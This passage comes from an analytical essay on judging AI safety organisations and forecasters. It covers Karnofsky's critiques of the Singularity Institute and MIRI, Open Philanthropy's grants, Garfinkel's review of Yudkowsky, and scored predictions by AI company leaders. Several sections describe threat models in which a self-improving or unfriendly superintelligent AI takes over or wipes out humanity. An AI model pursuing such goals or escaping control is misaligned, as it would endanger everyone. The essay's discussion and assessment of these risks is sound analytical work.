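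Another post in the series had called the Institute insufficiently transparent and accountable. A reader pointed out that the post's one concrete suggestion was a public list of the Institute's mistakes, and that GiveWell was about the only charity that had one. The same reader doubted that the Institute could report results as other charities do. The reader argued that a tuberculosis charity can count the cases it prevents for each dollar, but nobody could have measured the Manhattan Project in "cities destroyed per year" while it was under way. The critic replied that the demand came from a general scepticism about charities, borrowed from GiveWell, and that the post should have said so.

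The critic also narrowed the estimate that gave Yudkowsky less than one chance in a billion of success. It applied only to an attempt to build a safe AI with no more than a dozen collaborators, not to his networking and advocacy, which the critic now thought might be highly significant. In 2014 the critic added a note to the credibility post, explaining that it had relied on a somewhat unrepresentative picture of the Institute and that its concerns were legitimate but had mattered less than they seemed to at the time.

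The critic had overclaimed by the definition used here. "These remarks put off several people I know" was a fair report, but "donating to this organisation increases the risk of extinction" was a far stronger claim. A few conversations with an insider exposed much of the problem, and they could have taken place before publication.

### What Karnofsky asked the staff in 2011

Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray and others at the Institute in early 2011 and published his notes after they commented on them. The Institute was spending about $500,000 a year. It had taken in between $500,000 and $700,000 in the previous year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel, and had no immediate plans for more. Karnofsky therefore mainly wanted to know whether its existing donors should keep giving.

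He told the staff he agreed with many of their most controversial views, including that a badly designed AI could threaten human survival. But he saw no reason to think this team could do anything about it. He wanted to see achievements that many people attempt and few manage, such as patents, commercially viable inventions or publications in a relevant field. The Institute's publications were in philosophy, and he doubted that was relevant. Staff said Yudkowsky had been creating a programming language called Flare that might have impressed people, but had decided it was the wrong problem to solve. They also mentioned Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who had spent several days around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for someone with a good rebuttal to the Institute's ideas, found no one, and became a donor.

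The staff were less sure about patents and products, because anything useful for building advanced AI might help someone else build a dangerous one first. Karnofsky suggested working in harmless areas such as speech recognition and translation. But in 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, as a method for machine translation, which supports the staff's worry. The worry also makes this test harder for donors to use, because an organisation with no work to show can claim to be holding it back for safety, as one that believes its own warnings might really do.

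### The 2012 objections

In May 2012 Karnofsky explained on Less Wrong why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the Institute. He first summarised the Institute's argument. Within 20 to 100 years, someone might build a machine vastly more intelligent than people in every relevant way. The machine would act to maximise a utility function, a rule that scores possible outcomes, and nobody would be able to stop it. Unless its makers took great care to choose a "Friendly" function, the machine would wipe out humanity or worse. Somebody therefore had to develop a theory of Friendliness before anyone built the machine.

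His first objection was that following this plan would be extraordinarily dangerous. He put the chance of catastrophe above 90% even if the Institute built such a machine with a formal safety argument that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked. Cryptographers still find errors in security proofs despite decades of practice, and sometimes a proof is sound but defines security wrongly. The Institute itself held that a small error in the machine's goals would be fatal. He thought complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them.

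Karnofsky's second objection was that the Institute ignored the difference between a tool and an agent. Both calculate which action would best achieve some result, but a tool only reports the calculation to the user, while an agent carries out the action. Google Maps is a tool because it shows the best route and lets the driver decide whether to take it. Programmers can separate the calculation from the action in nearly all existing software, so he expected that they could do the same with a much more intelligent program, which could then help people design safe agents. The Institute's papers seemed to him to assume, without argument, that advanced AI would be an agent.

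Karnofsky also answered objections he had heard in conversation. Some people thought a very powerful AI would come from a program rewriting its own code, and that such a program would have to be an agent. He replied that the rewriting could stop after a set number of rounds and produce another tool. Others expected somebody to build an agent anyway to get ahead of rivals. He thought anyone reckless enough to do that would not wait for a theory of Friendliness either, so the remedy was security measures to stop them.

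His third objection was that the Institute's scenario depended on too many things going a particular way. Specialised AI might change the world so much beforehand that any theory written in 2012 would be useless, and he compared some of the Institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. Or programmers might find that making a system intelligent and making it behave well were much the same task, since they usually judged a program's intelligence by how useful it was. He thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

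Karnofsky had other doubts, for example about how soon such machines would arrive and whether they would attack people or negotiate with them. But he said he would have found the Institute's case strong enough to justify investment if those had been his only doubts.

Some of these objections were very confident too. Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for his first 90% figure, and he prefaced the second by saying that people know very little about the future of AI. If they know so little, he had weak grounds for being over 90% sure that one particular idea about it would not matter.

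### The tests of the organisation

Karnofsky then asked whether the Institute was an organisation worth betting on. GiveWell could assess a charity that hands out bed nets by looking at how bed nets had performed elsewhere, but the Institute proposed to do something nobody had done, so he felt he had to judge the competence of its people.

He had read a very large share of the Institute's publications and found no clear answer to any of his three objections. He counted this against the Institute because its aims included explaining the danger to the public. He also thought that arguments with enormous implications should have attracted more impressive supporters. Staff and friends had pointed him to Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. After hearing both men speak, he suspected that they disagreed with the Institute's specific views and supported it for other reasons, perhaps its conference.

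The Institute also seemed to avoid tests that it might fail. Its plans included goals such as designing a new website and publishing more papers, but nothing that would show whether it was succeeding at its main task. Its staff and supporters often implied that they were more rational than other people, and it was setting up a separate group to teach rationality. Supporters cited Yudkowsky's long series of essays on rationality as evidence. Karnofsky had enjoyed the essays, but thought they no more proved rationality than good essays about basketball prove that the writer can play. Successful businesses, prestigious awards or clear innovations would have persuaded him. He also noticed that the staff seemed to spend most of their time on blog posts, training and popular books, although the official goal was to build a safe AI or develop the theory for one.

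Finally, the Institute had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, or 22% of its $541,080 budget for that year. Karnofsky saw this as a major failure of hiring or internal controls, and he had found no satisfactory public account of what had happened.

He used only public information, praised the staff's sincerity and said the new leadership seemed an improvement. He also promised to read an official reply of up to 50,000 words.

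### The Institute's replies

Luke Muehlhauser, then the Institute's executive director, read a draft and told Karnofsky he generally agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially those about past organisational competence, or incorrect but not clearly rebutted in the Institute's writing. This is better evidence than Karnofsky could have gathered from outside, because Muehlhauser could see the organisation's records and had reason to defend it. Karnofsky counted the admission significantly in the Institute's favour, since people who acknowledge a problem are more likely to fix it.

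In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), Yudkowsky thanked Karnofsky for a detailed and helpful critique, and replied only to the part about tool AI. Yudkowsky had argued in an earlier essay that even a machine that only answers questions needs goals, because it has to decide how to think, what information to collect and which of countless possible answers to give. Karnofsky had found this vague, and thought it failed to explain why ordinary software works without such goals.

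In the exchange that followed, Muehlhauser said that a tool would have safety problems of its own, and that comparing tools with other designs was part of a Friendly AI researcher's job. Karnofsky replied that if the Institute's mission was that broad, it needed to show more evidence that it could carry it out. Muehlhauser's main examples were Yudkowsky's essays, his popular Harry Potter fan fiction and the Summit. All three had drawn attention to the Institute's ideas, but none was research on AI safety.

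### How Karnofsky changed his mind

By September 2016 Karnofsky was running the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker that had grown out of GiveWell. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) announced that he had gone from sceptic to advocate of work on the dangers of advanced AI. He gave the full story in a longer personal document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*.

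He thought his biggest mistake had been to conclude, from the lack of endorsements, that AI experts probably had strong objections to the Institute's arguments they had not bothered to publish. He had drawn this conclusion because he assumed that any important topic has a community of experts. He had guessed that the difference between tools and agents was one of their objections.

Karnofsky then moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people in the field. Their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the Institute's topics, or afraid of seeming unserious if they discussed them, but did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the danger. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which made much the same case as the Institute, but more clearly. Karnofsky had skimmed it before publication and would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore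 or attack it. But the book received a lot of favourable attention, and the AI researcher Stuart Russell agreed that there was a problem in giving machines the right values. Karnofsky saw no AI researcher use his argument about tools, and friends told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. A conference on AI safety in early 2015 convinced him that the hidden objections did not exist.

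He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought about the problem more than Bostrom and some of the staff at MIRI, as the Institute was now called. He also learned more about reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding it for results. It seemed to him that this method might make agents easier to build than tools, and that modern systems might be too opaque to show their reasoning the way Google Maps shows a route.

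Karnofsky also partly gave up his insistence on feedback. Reading about the history of philanthropy and science, he found more people than he expected who had been right mainly by thinking hard, including Jeremy Bentham, who argued for abolishing slavery and decriminalising homosexuality. Such examples are weak evidence unless someone also counts the people whose reasoning led them badly wrong. Karnofsky was aware of this, and said he had looked for bad errors and found fewer than he expected. He still considered feedback powerful and thought many people concerned with existential risk undervalued it.

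### Open Philanthropy's reviews of MIRI

Karnofsky changed his mind about the danger but was still not enthusiastic about MIRI's research. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, after rejecting a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years that would have paid for four to six more researchers. MIRI (2016) said the award was its largest grant so far and its second-largest single contribution.

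The review behind the decision was unusually thorough. MIRI submitted five pieces of recent work that it considered among its best. Most were about how a computer system should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove. Four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, shared the review of the four written pieces. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy staff member, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research and how it might make AI safer.

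Overall, the reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. One paper was an exception, since its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it. Another received very mixed reviews. The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. They also agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the method behind today's systems.

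MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably not be impressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made real progress. If that was right, the lukewarm reviews were weak evidence of how much progress it had made. But an organisation with poor results would also want donors to believe this, and Open Philanthropy could not find a compelling alternative way to settle the question.

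The donor made the grant mainly because it was unsure of its own verdict, wanted more people working on the problem, and credited MIRI with writing about the difficulty of giving machines human values as early as 2001, when few others paid attention to it. It also thought that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem, or afraid to work on it in case others linked them with MIRI. This is very close to what multifoliaterose had said in 2010, and it comes from people who knew the field and had talked to MIRI at length. The donor also believed that MIRI had done much to publicise the problem, which supports Shulman's favourable judgment, but nobody has measured which effect was larger.

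Open Philanthropy (2017) then raised its support to $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year. The main reason was a very positive review of one of the five pieces, a result on "logical induction", by an outside researcher whom people in machine learning generally regarded as outstanding. Most of the advisers' opinions and arguments still left Open Philanthropy sceptical. Given the optimizer's curse, even mediocre work could be expected to receive one enthusiastic review among a dozen or so others. Open Philanthropy concluded from this review only that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of turning out to be extremely valuable. It also worried less that a large grant would look like an endorsement, because it had by then made several others in the field. In February 2019 it recommended another $2,652,500 over two years (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence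 Research Institute*, 2019).

### How the 2012 objections have aged

Karnofsky's argument about tools seemed sound for a while after chatbots appeared. Like Google Maps, a chatbot answers a question and leaves the user to act on the answer, and it can give informed answers on many subjects without pursuing a grand plan. But companies have since turned the models behind chatbots into agents that write and run software, use websites and work through long tasks with little supervision. Karnofsky was right that programmers can separate calculating an action from carrying it out, but wrong to expect that mostly reckless people would join the two. Companies built agents as ordinary products because customers will pay more for finished work than for advice.

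The Institute was also partly wrong. It expected programmers to have to choose a utility function for the machine. Today's agents are instead trained on enormous amounts of text and then on examples, ratings and rewards, and nobody can point to where in the program their goals are written. This makes their goals harder to check than either side expected in 2012, which supports the Institute's general worry more than its proposed solution.

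The first objection has held up best. No developer has relied entirely on a proof of safety, and they all release systems, see what goes wrong and adjust them. The Institute could answer that this works only while mistakes are survivable, and nothing that has happened so far could disprove this.

The third objection was half right. Progress has come through a series of systems, each somewhat better than the last, and developers do train usefulness and good behaviour partly together. The theory MIRI was working on has played little part in this, as Karnofsky and the 2016 advisers expected. However, Karnofsky had also given odds of over 90% that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out not to matter. By early 2015 he considered it a real risk, and AI companies now employ teams to work on it. MIRI's stakes claim has held up much better than its authority claim. According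 to Karnofsky's 2016 account, its staff had once seriously thought they might build general AI themselves, well ahead of anyone else. They have not, so a donor who doubted that they would was right.

### Where the assessor's impressions come in

Some parts of these assessments don't depend on who makes them. Anyone with the accounts can calculate what share of the budget the thief took, and anyone can count publications or ask a named supporter what he believes. The critics were mostly right on these points, and the Institute often admitted it. Karnofsky noted in 2016 that MIRI had since improved its operations and fixed some of the faults he had described.

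The larger judgments depended much more on who was judging. In 2012 Karnofsky took the silence of AI experts as a strong sign that the Institute was wrong, but by 2016 he thought it meant only that they had not looked into the matter. Even after all their reviews, Open Philanthropy's staff wrote that one could argue for giving MIRI anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and they chose a figure partly for the attitude it would signal. Of the four advisers, Christiano had thought about the subject longest and was the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand it better. He had also collaborated with MIRI, which is one reason Open Philanthropy asked for papers mainly by newer staff.

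The assessors also belonged to a small circle, so their verdicts are less independent than they appear. Amodei commented on Karnofsky's 2012 draft and reviewed MIRI's papers in 2016. Nick Beckstead, who led the 2016 investigation, had commented on the same draft and shared a house with Karnofsky. Karnofsky disclosed this himself. He thought his changing social circle had been a relatively minor influence on his views, which may be right, but people are poor judges of what has influenced them.

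According to Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, he left the organisation in April 2024 and later joined Amodei's company, Anthropic. He argued in an interview with the podcast host Wiblin that humanity was handling the arrival of AGI about as badly as possible, but that Anthropic was managing to compete while putting safety first. He knows far more about Anthropic than he knew about the Singularity Institute, but he also works there, so a donor or legislator should want the same outside evidence for his claim about Anthropic that he asked of the Institute in 2011.

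## Track records of individual leaders

Anyone can check online whether a prediction came true by its stated date, whereas assessing an organisation takes months of work and access to its staff. For most outsiders, a leader's past predictions are the best evidence of how much to discount new ones, if someone collects and scores them fairly.

### Scoring a record

A fair scorer first gathers every dated prediction the person made in interviews, blog posts and investor calls, whether or not it came true, then decides what would count as success before checking the outcomes. For example, "AI will write 90% of code" could refer to one company or the whole world, and to all the code that programs generate or only the code that companies keep. A scorer who chooses between these readings after seeing the outcome can decide whether the prediction succeeded.

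Judging the record also requires a baseline, the score a simple rule would have earned. Suppose a company head announces every January, with 90% confidence, that a product will arrive that year, and it arrives in the sixth year. The leader's Brier score, where lower is better, is (5 × 0.81 + 0.01) / 6 = 0.68. An outsider who knew nothing about the product and said 10% every year would have done far better, scoring (5 × 0.01 + 0.81) / 6 = 0.14.

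A leader whose product arrives late was still right that it would come, and anyone who called it impossible was wrong. Scorers can separate lateness from failure by dividing the actual wait by the predicted one. In May 2016 Elon Musk's car company, Tesla, moved its target date for building 500,000 cars a year from 2020 to 2018. It built about 510,000 in 2020, as first planned, so the wait was a little under twice as long as the new plan allowed. If a product has not arrived yet, dividing the time elapsed so far by the predicted wait gives a minimum for the ratio.

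### Why lists of mistakes mislead

A list of only a leader's failed predictions, or only the successful ones, doesn't show how well calibrated the leader is. If a leader makes 100 predictions with 80% confidence in each and 80 come true, the leader is perfectly calibrated, yet a critic could accurately list 20 confident failures and an admirer could accurately list 80 successes. People who make more public predictions also leave more failures to find, so a long list of errors may only reflect how many predictions someone has made.

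Critics and admirers should also hold good and bad predictions to the same standard. In a 2021 discussion with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky said that events had favoured his views over those of Robin Hanson, whom he had debated in 2008. He also credited Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind with predicting that deep learning would work and that his company could master Go, and Dario Amodei with predicting that enlarging language models would keep improving them. A critic objected that none of this was a track record, because nobody had set probabilities or rules for judging the predictions in advance. The same critic later welcomed a list of Yudkowsky's bad predictions that had the same defects, and one of Yudkowsky's defenders complained of a double standard. The critic answered that if someone claims to have predicted well, it is fair to point out statements that look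 wrong, even if nobody can score them. That seems right, but the defender also had a point, because informal predictions are weak evidence whichever side they favour.

### Garfinkel's review of Yudkowsky

The list comes from *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, which Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, wrote in 2022 after Yudkowsky published an essay that treated extinction from AI as virtually certain. Garfinkel thought many people had adopted this estimate out of respect for Yudkowsky, or for others who were deferring to him. He argued that it deserved no more weight than the estimate of any other intelligent person who had spent a long time on the subject.

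Garfinkel's earliest example concerns nanotechnology, the construction of materials and machines atom by atom. In 1999 Yudkowsky noted that Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised the idea, expected it around 2013, and wrote that his own guess was "no later than 2010". The technology had not arrived by then. Yudkowsky considered deliberate misuse a virtual certainty and thought nanotechnology could destroy the planet, so he hoped that superintelligent AI would come first. As Garfinkel understands it, this was a large part of the reason for founding the Singularity Institute, which originally planned to build such an AI itself.

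In 2001 Yudkowsky expected his small team's final AI to surpass human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". That period has passed, and the team did not build such an AI. According to the Institute's documentation for Flare, a programming language Yudkowsky later abandoned, the language would solve problems that nobody could realistically solve in any other. As late as 2005 he seems to have thought that a very small group of brilliant programmers could build a general AI from his theory.

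Garfinkel regards the predictions about nanotechnology and the team's AI as clear failures. But the 2001 date was more tentative than it appears in his review, because the original passage went on to call it "only a guess" that depended heavily on funding.

The 2008 debate with Hanson is harder to score. Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers in a basement who find some deep insights and write an AI that can reprogram itself and soon becomes powerful enough to take over the world. They would need little computing power. His reasons were that the human genome fits into less than a gigabyte, that the brain does not look very complicated next to a computer operating system, and that a small difference in design between chimpanzees and humans made an enormous difference to what they could achieve. Hanson replied that Yudkowsky underrated computing power and accumulated content, such as data.

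Garfinkel pointed out that even if a program of ten million lines could match a human mind, training it might take so much computing that computing would be the main constraint. Since 2008, progress has come largely from companies training fairly compact programs on huge amounts of data with enormous numbers of chips. Hanson was therefore closer to the truth about what AI would need. But he had also praised Cyc, a project to write common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, which Garfinkel calls a clear dead end.

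Garfinkel also wrote that Yudkowsky had suggested economic output might plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. The actual exchange, given in a footnote, is less extreme. Hanson had raised the number, and Yudkowsky replied that it "doesn't sound right" except perhaps for the last stage, after an AI had nanotechnology. Yudkowsky expected some years of work before the AI reached a critical point. Garfinkel's argument that the prediction would still be very extreme with ten orders of magnitude and a delay is fair, but a reader who skipped the footnote would get a worse impression of Yudkowsky than the transcript supports.

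Other examples have not been settled by events, so whether they count as errors depends on how convincing one finds the leader's arguments. Yudkowsky recalled putting the chance of doom at around 50% in the early 2010s. Garfinkel thinks the arguments available at the time had large gaps, mainly because they relied on AI improving very suddenly, and that Yudkowsky wrote as if they were close to decisive. He makes a similar complaint about a 2016 talk in which Yudkowsky used theorems about rational choice to predict how advanced AI would behave.

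Garfinkel called the examples in his review of Yudkowsky's record "cherry-picked" and expected a full survey to be more flattering. He said he had not properly read some of the works he mentioned, and thought there was about a 50% chance that he would later want to correct something. After the discussion, he explained that the examples came from reading old papers and mailing lists to learn the history of the field. The reading had given him the impression that a dramatic and confident belief about technology guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career, and that these beliefs had turned out to be wrong or overconfident. He planned to argue this openly, then realised he could not show that the examples were representative. He also said he might remove the example about rational choice, because commenters had shown him a more favourable reading of it. But he still believed the record suggested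 a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

The review is somewhat stronger than the label "cherry-picked" implies, because Yudkowsky had organised years of work around some of the beliefs it covers, so they matter more than stray remarks. It is good evidence that he has been badly overconfident on important questions more than once. It cannot show how often he is wrong, because nobody counted the predictions he got right.

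### Originality and calibration

Oliver Habryka, who runs Less Wrong, thought that quoting Yudkowsky's 1999 essay was like digging up someone's schoolwork. Yudkowsky was about twenty when he wrote it, and he tells visitors to his website to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person. Garfinkel answered that very few people of that age conclude that a technology will soon kill everyone, start an organisation to prevent it and spend years on it. Another participant added that disowning a bad prediction does not remove it from the record. Habryka replied that visibly learning from a mistake is still a reason to expect fewer mistakes in future.

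Yudkowsky had already discussed his early forecasts the year before, in a dialogue that quoted him as expecting a self-improving AI in 2020 and a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. He excused the lack of probabilities by saying that almost nobody attached them to forecasts in 1999. This was probably true of the people around him, but weather forecasters had been doing it for half a century, and Hanson had proposed betting on scientific questions in 1990. His better defence was that it is healthier to be plainly wrong, and notice, than to protect oneself with a range of dates too wide to refute.

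Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, replied differently. He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but considered him one of the few best thinkers in the world on a very difficult subject. He wrote that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground, and that people with cleaner records had often made no large claims. Yudkowsky was writing about the dangers of AGI when very few others took the subject seriously, and much of the field has since moved towards his views.

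Garfinkel accepted that Yudkowsky was unusually original, but did not think this made his probabilities more reliable. He wrote that the first person to take seriously the idea that COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory is not necessarily the best judge of whether it did. Pioneers may be attached to their theories, and may be early because they believe things more strongly than the evidence supports. They have usually thought about the question for longer than anyone else, which is a reason to trust their judgment, but outsiders can credit them with the idea without adopting their probability estimates.

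Ngo doubted that the exact chance of extinction from AI mattered much in practice. Rohin Shah, who also works on AI safety, disagreed, and gave the example of a donor choosing between AI and engineered pandemics. Preventing extinction from a pandemic only helps if AI does not kill everyone anyway. A 50% chance of extinction from AI therefore halves the value of work on pandemics. A 95% chance divides it by 20, and a 99.99% chance, a figure that people had attributed to Yudkowsky second-hand, divides it by 10,000.

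Ngo replied that nobody should take such figures literally. Suppose a project is worthwhile only if certain claims are true, and that Yudkowsky gives them a 90% chance while everyone else gives them 10%. A donor who halves Yudkowsky's figure for overconfidence and gives the result 30% of the weight arrives at

0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.1 ≈ 0.2

which makes the project look about twice as good as it does to everyone else. A factor of two rarely decides whether to fund research whose value is so uncertain. Each calculation is right for its own purpose. Researchers looking for neglected ideas should care most about originality, but a donor dividing a budget between two dangers needs calibrated probabilities, and Yudkowsky's record is a reason to get them from someone else.

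### The bet on the mathematics olympiad

Yudkowsky and Christiano both took the danger from AI seriously, but Yudkowsky expected life to go on much as usual until the world suddenly began to end, while Christiano expected growth to accelerate smoothly beforehand. Christiano offered to bet on almost any measurable trend, but they struggled to find a question they disagreed on because both tended to forecast the next few years by extending current trends.

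Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually settled on a bet about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) gives the terms, which were whether an AI built before one of the contests from 2022 to 2025 could win a gold medal in it under the contest's time limits. Christiano put the chance at 8%. Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more, and Christiano used 16% when Yudkowsky did not raise it. Christiano also gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem in one of those contests.

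Yudkowsky and Christiano bet credibility instead of money. Yudkowsky had given the event a 16% probability and Christiano 8%, so Yudkowsky would gain one bit on a logarithmic scale if it happened (log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1). If it did not happen, Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit (log₂(0.92/0.84)), because both had thought that result more likely. A gain of one bit means that an observer who trusted the two men equally should now give Yudkowsky's views twice as much weight as Christiano's. Christiano later thought this rule was too strong for a question neither had studied carefully.

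In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at that year's International Math Olympiad (IMO), scoring 35 points out of 42, enough for gold, according to *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports OpenAI's statement that the model worked under the same rules as the students, in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access. OpenAI had not officially entered, and it graded its own result. Google DeepMind had entered and also reached gold level, and the organisers certified its result, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). Christiano conceded the bet, and the play-money prediction market on it, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, closed in December.

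The public challenge that inspired Yudkowsky's bet required developers to release the AI openly before the contest. Yudkowsky called that requirement a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and bet only on whether the capability would exist. OpenAI's winning model was unreleased, so it would not have counted under the challenge's rules.

The event to which Christiano gave a 4% chance also nearly happened. In 2024 Google DeepMind's system solved problem 6, which only five students managed. But Christiano had defined the hardest problem as number 6, or as number 3 if number 6 was algebra and number 3 was combinatorics. Number 3 therefore counted in 2024, and the system failed to solve it. The system had also taken up to three days on some problems. In 2025 number 6 counted, and OpenAI's model could not solve it.

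Yudkowsky won, but neither man had expected the event. Their Brier scores on it are 0.71 for Yudkowsky and 0.85 for Christiano, far worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored. Shortly after they announced the bet, one trader pushed the market down from 58% to 40%, but even a 40% forecast would have scored 0.36. A commenter said at the time that most people working in deep learning would go higher than Yudkowsky's 16%, though not all of them would have. Alexander Wei, who announced OpenAI's gold medal, recalled that in 2021 he had expected AI to score only 30% on a much easier set of mathematics problems by July 2025, and had thought everyone else too optimistic.

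Christiano had also written down beforehand how losing would change his mind, which forecasters rarely do. He expected to raise his probability of AI transforming the world by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and of a very sudden take-off from 30% to about 50%. He warned that the bet was mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. The result is some evidence of how quickly AI learned mathematics, but very little evidence of whether AI will end the world.

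### A bet on the end of the world

Yudkowsky has also bet directly on extinction. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid him $100, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI acting against human interests has not ended the world by 1 January 2030 (Caplan, 2017). Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the surface of the Earth then. Yudkowsky received his money in advance, since he could not collect it after the world ended.

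The bet between Caplan and Yudkowsky is weak evidence of what either man believes, although people often cite it as a sign of their views. Caplan will double his money over thirteen years, a return of 5.5% a year after inflation, and he described the bet as mainly a wager that real interest rates would stay below that. If the world ends, his $100 would have been just as worthless in a savings account. Unless Yudkowsky failed to pay, Caplan would therefore profit in every future in which he could spend the money, whatever he thought of the danger.

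Yudkowsky explained his side in the comments on Caplan's announcement. Caplan had never lost a public bet and Yudkowsky had just lost two, each worth thousands of dollars, so Yudkowsky jokingly proposed using Caplan's luck to keep the world in existence. He stressed that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view about 2030, but added that survival until then had seemed like the most he could reasonably ask for. Reporting the bet as a sincere forecast of doom by 2030 would be unfair to him.

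The two bets he lost are more informative. In 2016 he bet against Donald Trump winning the presidency and against AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, beating the champion Lee Sedol. Skilled forecasters from Tetlock's project were on the same side both times. Although he is famous for alarming predictions about AI, he lost money on AlphaGo because he underestimated it.

Another reader reported paying Yudkowsky $10 in 2008. In return, Yudkowsky would pay $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody built a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals and the world survived. Ignoring interest, he could expect a profit only if he thought the chance of both happening was below 1%. This fits his later near-certainty that such an AI would be fatal, but he also keeps the $10 if nobody ever builds one.

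### What company leaders predicted

Heads of AI companies have made many predictions with specific dates, often about products they sell. The table lists some of these, with outcomes as of early October 2026. Like Garfinkel's list, it is a sample, so it cannot show how often any of these people are right.

| Speaker and date | Prediction | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, November 2016 | Deep learning will "do better than radiologists" within five years | November 2021 | Failed as a claim about the whole job |
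| Elon Musk, April 2019 | "Next year for sure, we will have over a million robotaxis on the road" | End of 2020 | Failed |
| Sam Altman, March 2021 | Programs "will read legal documents and give medical advice" within five years | March 2026 | Came true early |
| Mustafa Suleyman, June 2023 | "LLM hallucinations will be largely eliminated by 2025" | End of 2025 at the latest | Failed |
| Musk, April 2024 | AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" | End of 2025 | Failed on any ordinary reading |
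| Altman, January 2025 | "In 2025, we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" | End of 2025 | Partly true |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI will be "writing 90% of the code" in three to six months | September 2025 | Very probably failed outside a few firms |
| Amodei, May 2025 | AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% in one to five years | May 2030 | Open |
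| Suleyman, February 2026 | AI will fully automate most tasks in office work within 12 to 18 months | August 2027 | Open |
| Musk, August 2026 | AI will be able to do all digital work | End of 2027 | Open |

### Musk's moving deadlines

One way to assess someone who keeps missing deadlines is to measure how quickly the deadlines move back. In October 2016 Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In 2019 he promised a million robotaxis in 2020, counting customers' cars that Tesla would upgrade with new software. Tesla began selling rides in June 2025, in a small number of cars in Austin with an employee in the passenger seat. The next month he said the service would probably reach half the US population by the end of the year, but it fell far short. Over nearly nine years, his date for self-driving cars moved back by about eight, so at almost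 any time in that period "next year" was best read as an unspecified future date.

His dates for superhuman AI have moved much less. In July 2020 he said AI would be vastly smarter than humans in under five years, and in April 2024 he gave the end of 2025 as the date. In January 2026 he said it might happen by the end of that year and no later than 2027. His deadline moved back roughly two years over five and a half years, as one would expect from someone who is too optimistic but partly tracking real progress.

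However, he has never specified how to test whether an AI is smarter than any human. The olympiad, held five months before his 2025 deadline, provides one comparison in a subject that suits computers. Five students got full marks, but neither company's AI did. The psychologist Gary Marcus publicly offered him a bet on the claim in 2024.

People who dismissed robotaxis altogether were also wrong. In October 2020, within the year Musk had named, Google's sister company Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in part of Phoenix, Arizona. Musk was roughly right about when the technology would first work, but the prediction that mattered to his investors was the one about Tesla, and it was badly wrong.

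### Amodei on code and jobs

Amodei predicted at the Council on Foreign Relations on 10 March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and "essentially all" of it within a year, though he added that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted. In October 2025 he said AI was already writing 90% of the code at Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with.

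Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The true figure could be 90% or more, but Anthropic would probably have said so if it were. The report therefore appears to conflict with what Amodei said in October 2025, though he may have been counting differently, for example by including code that staff later discarded.

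Anthropic's figure cannot settle whether the prediction came true, because the company calculated it and outsiders cannot check it. Amodei also did not say whose code he meant, and the natural reading is code in general. Anthropic's programmers use the company's models more heavily than almost anyone else, so the share of their code that AI writes is weak evidence about the average firm. A large AI share also does not mean that people write less code. If programmers who write 100 lines a day start using an AI that adds 400 more, AI writes 80% of the code while they write as much as before.

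The figure is better evidence against the prediction than for it. The company best placed to reach 90% reported only "over 80%" eight months after the deadline, so the rest of the industry had very probably not reached 90% by September 2025. But a rise from a few per cent to over 80% in about fifteen months is extremely fast. A prediction in March 2025 that AI would never write more than a tenth of a serious company's code would have been much further from the truth than Amodei's.

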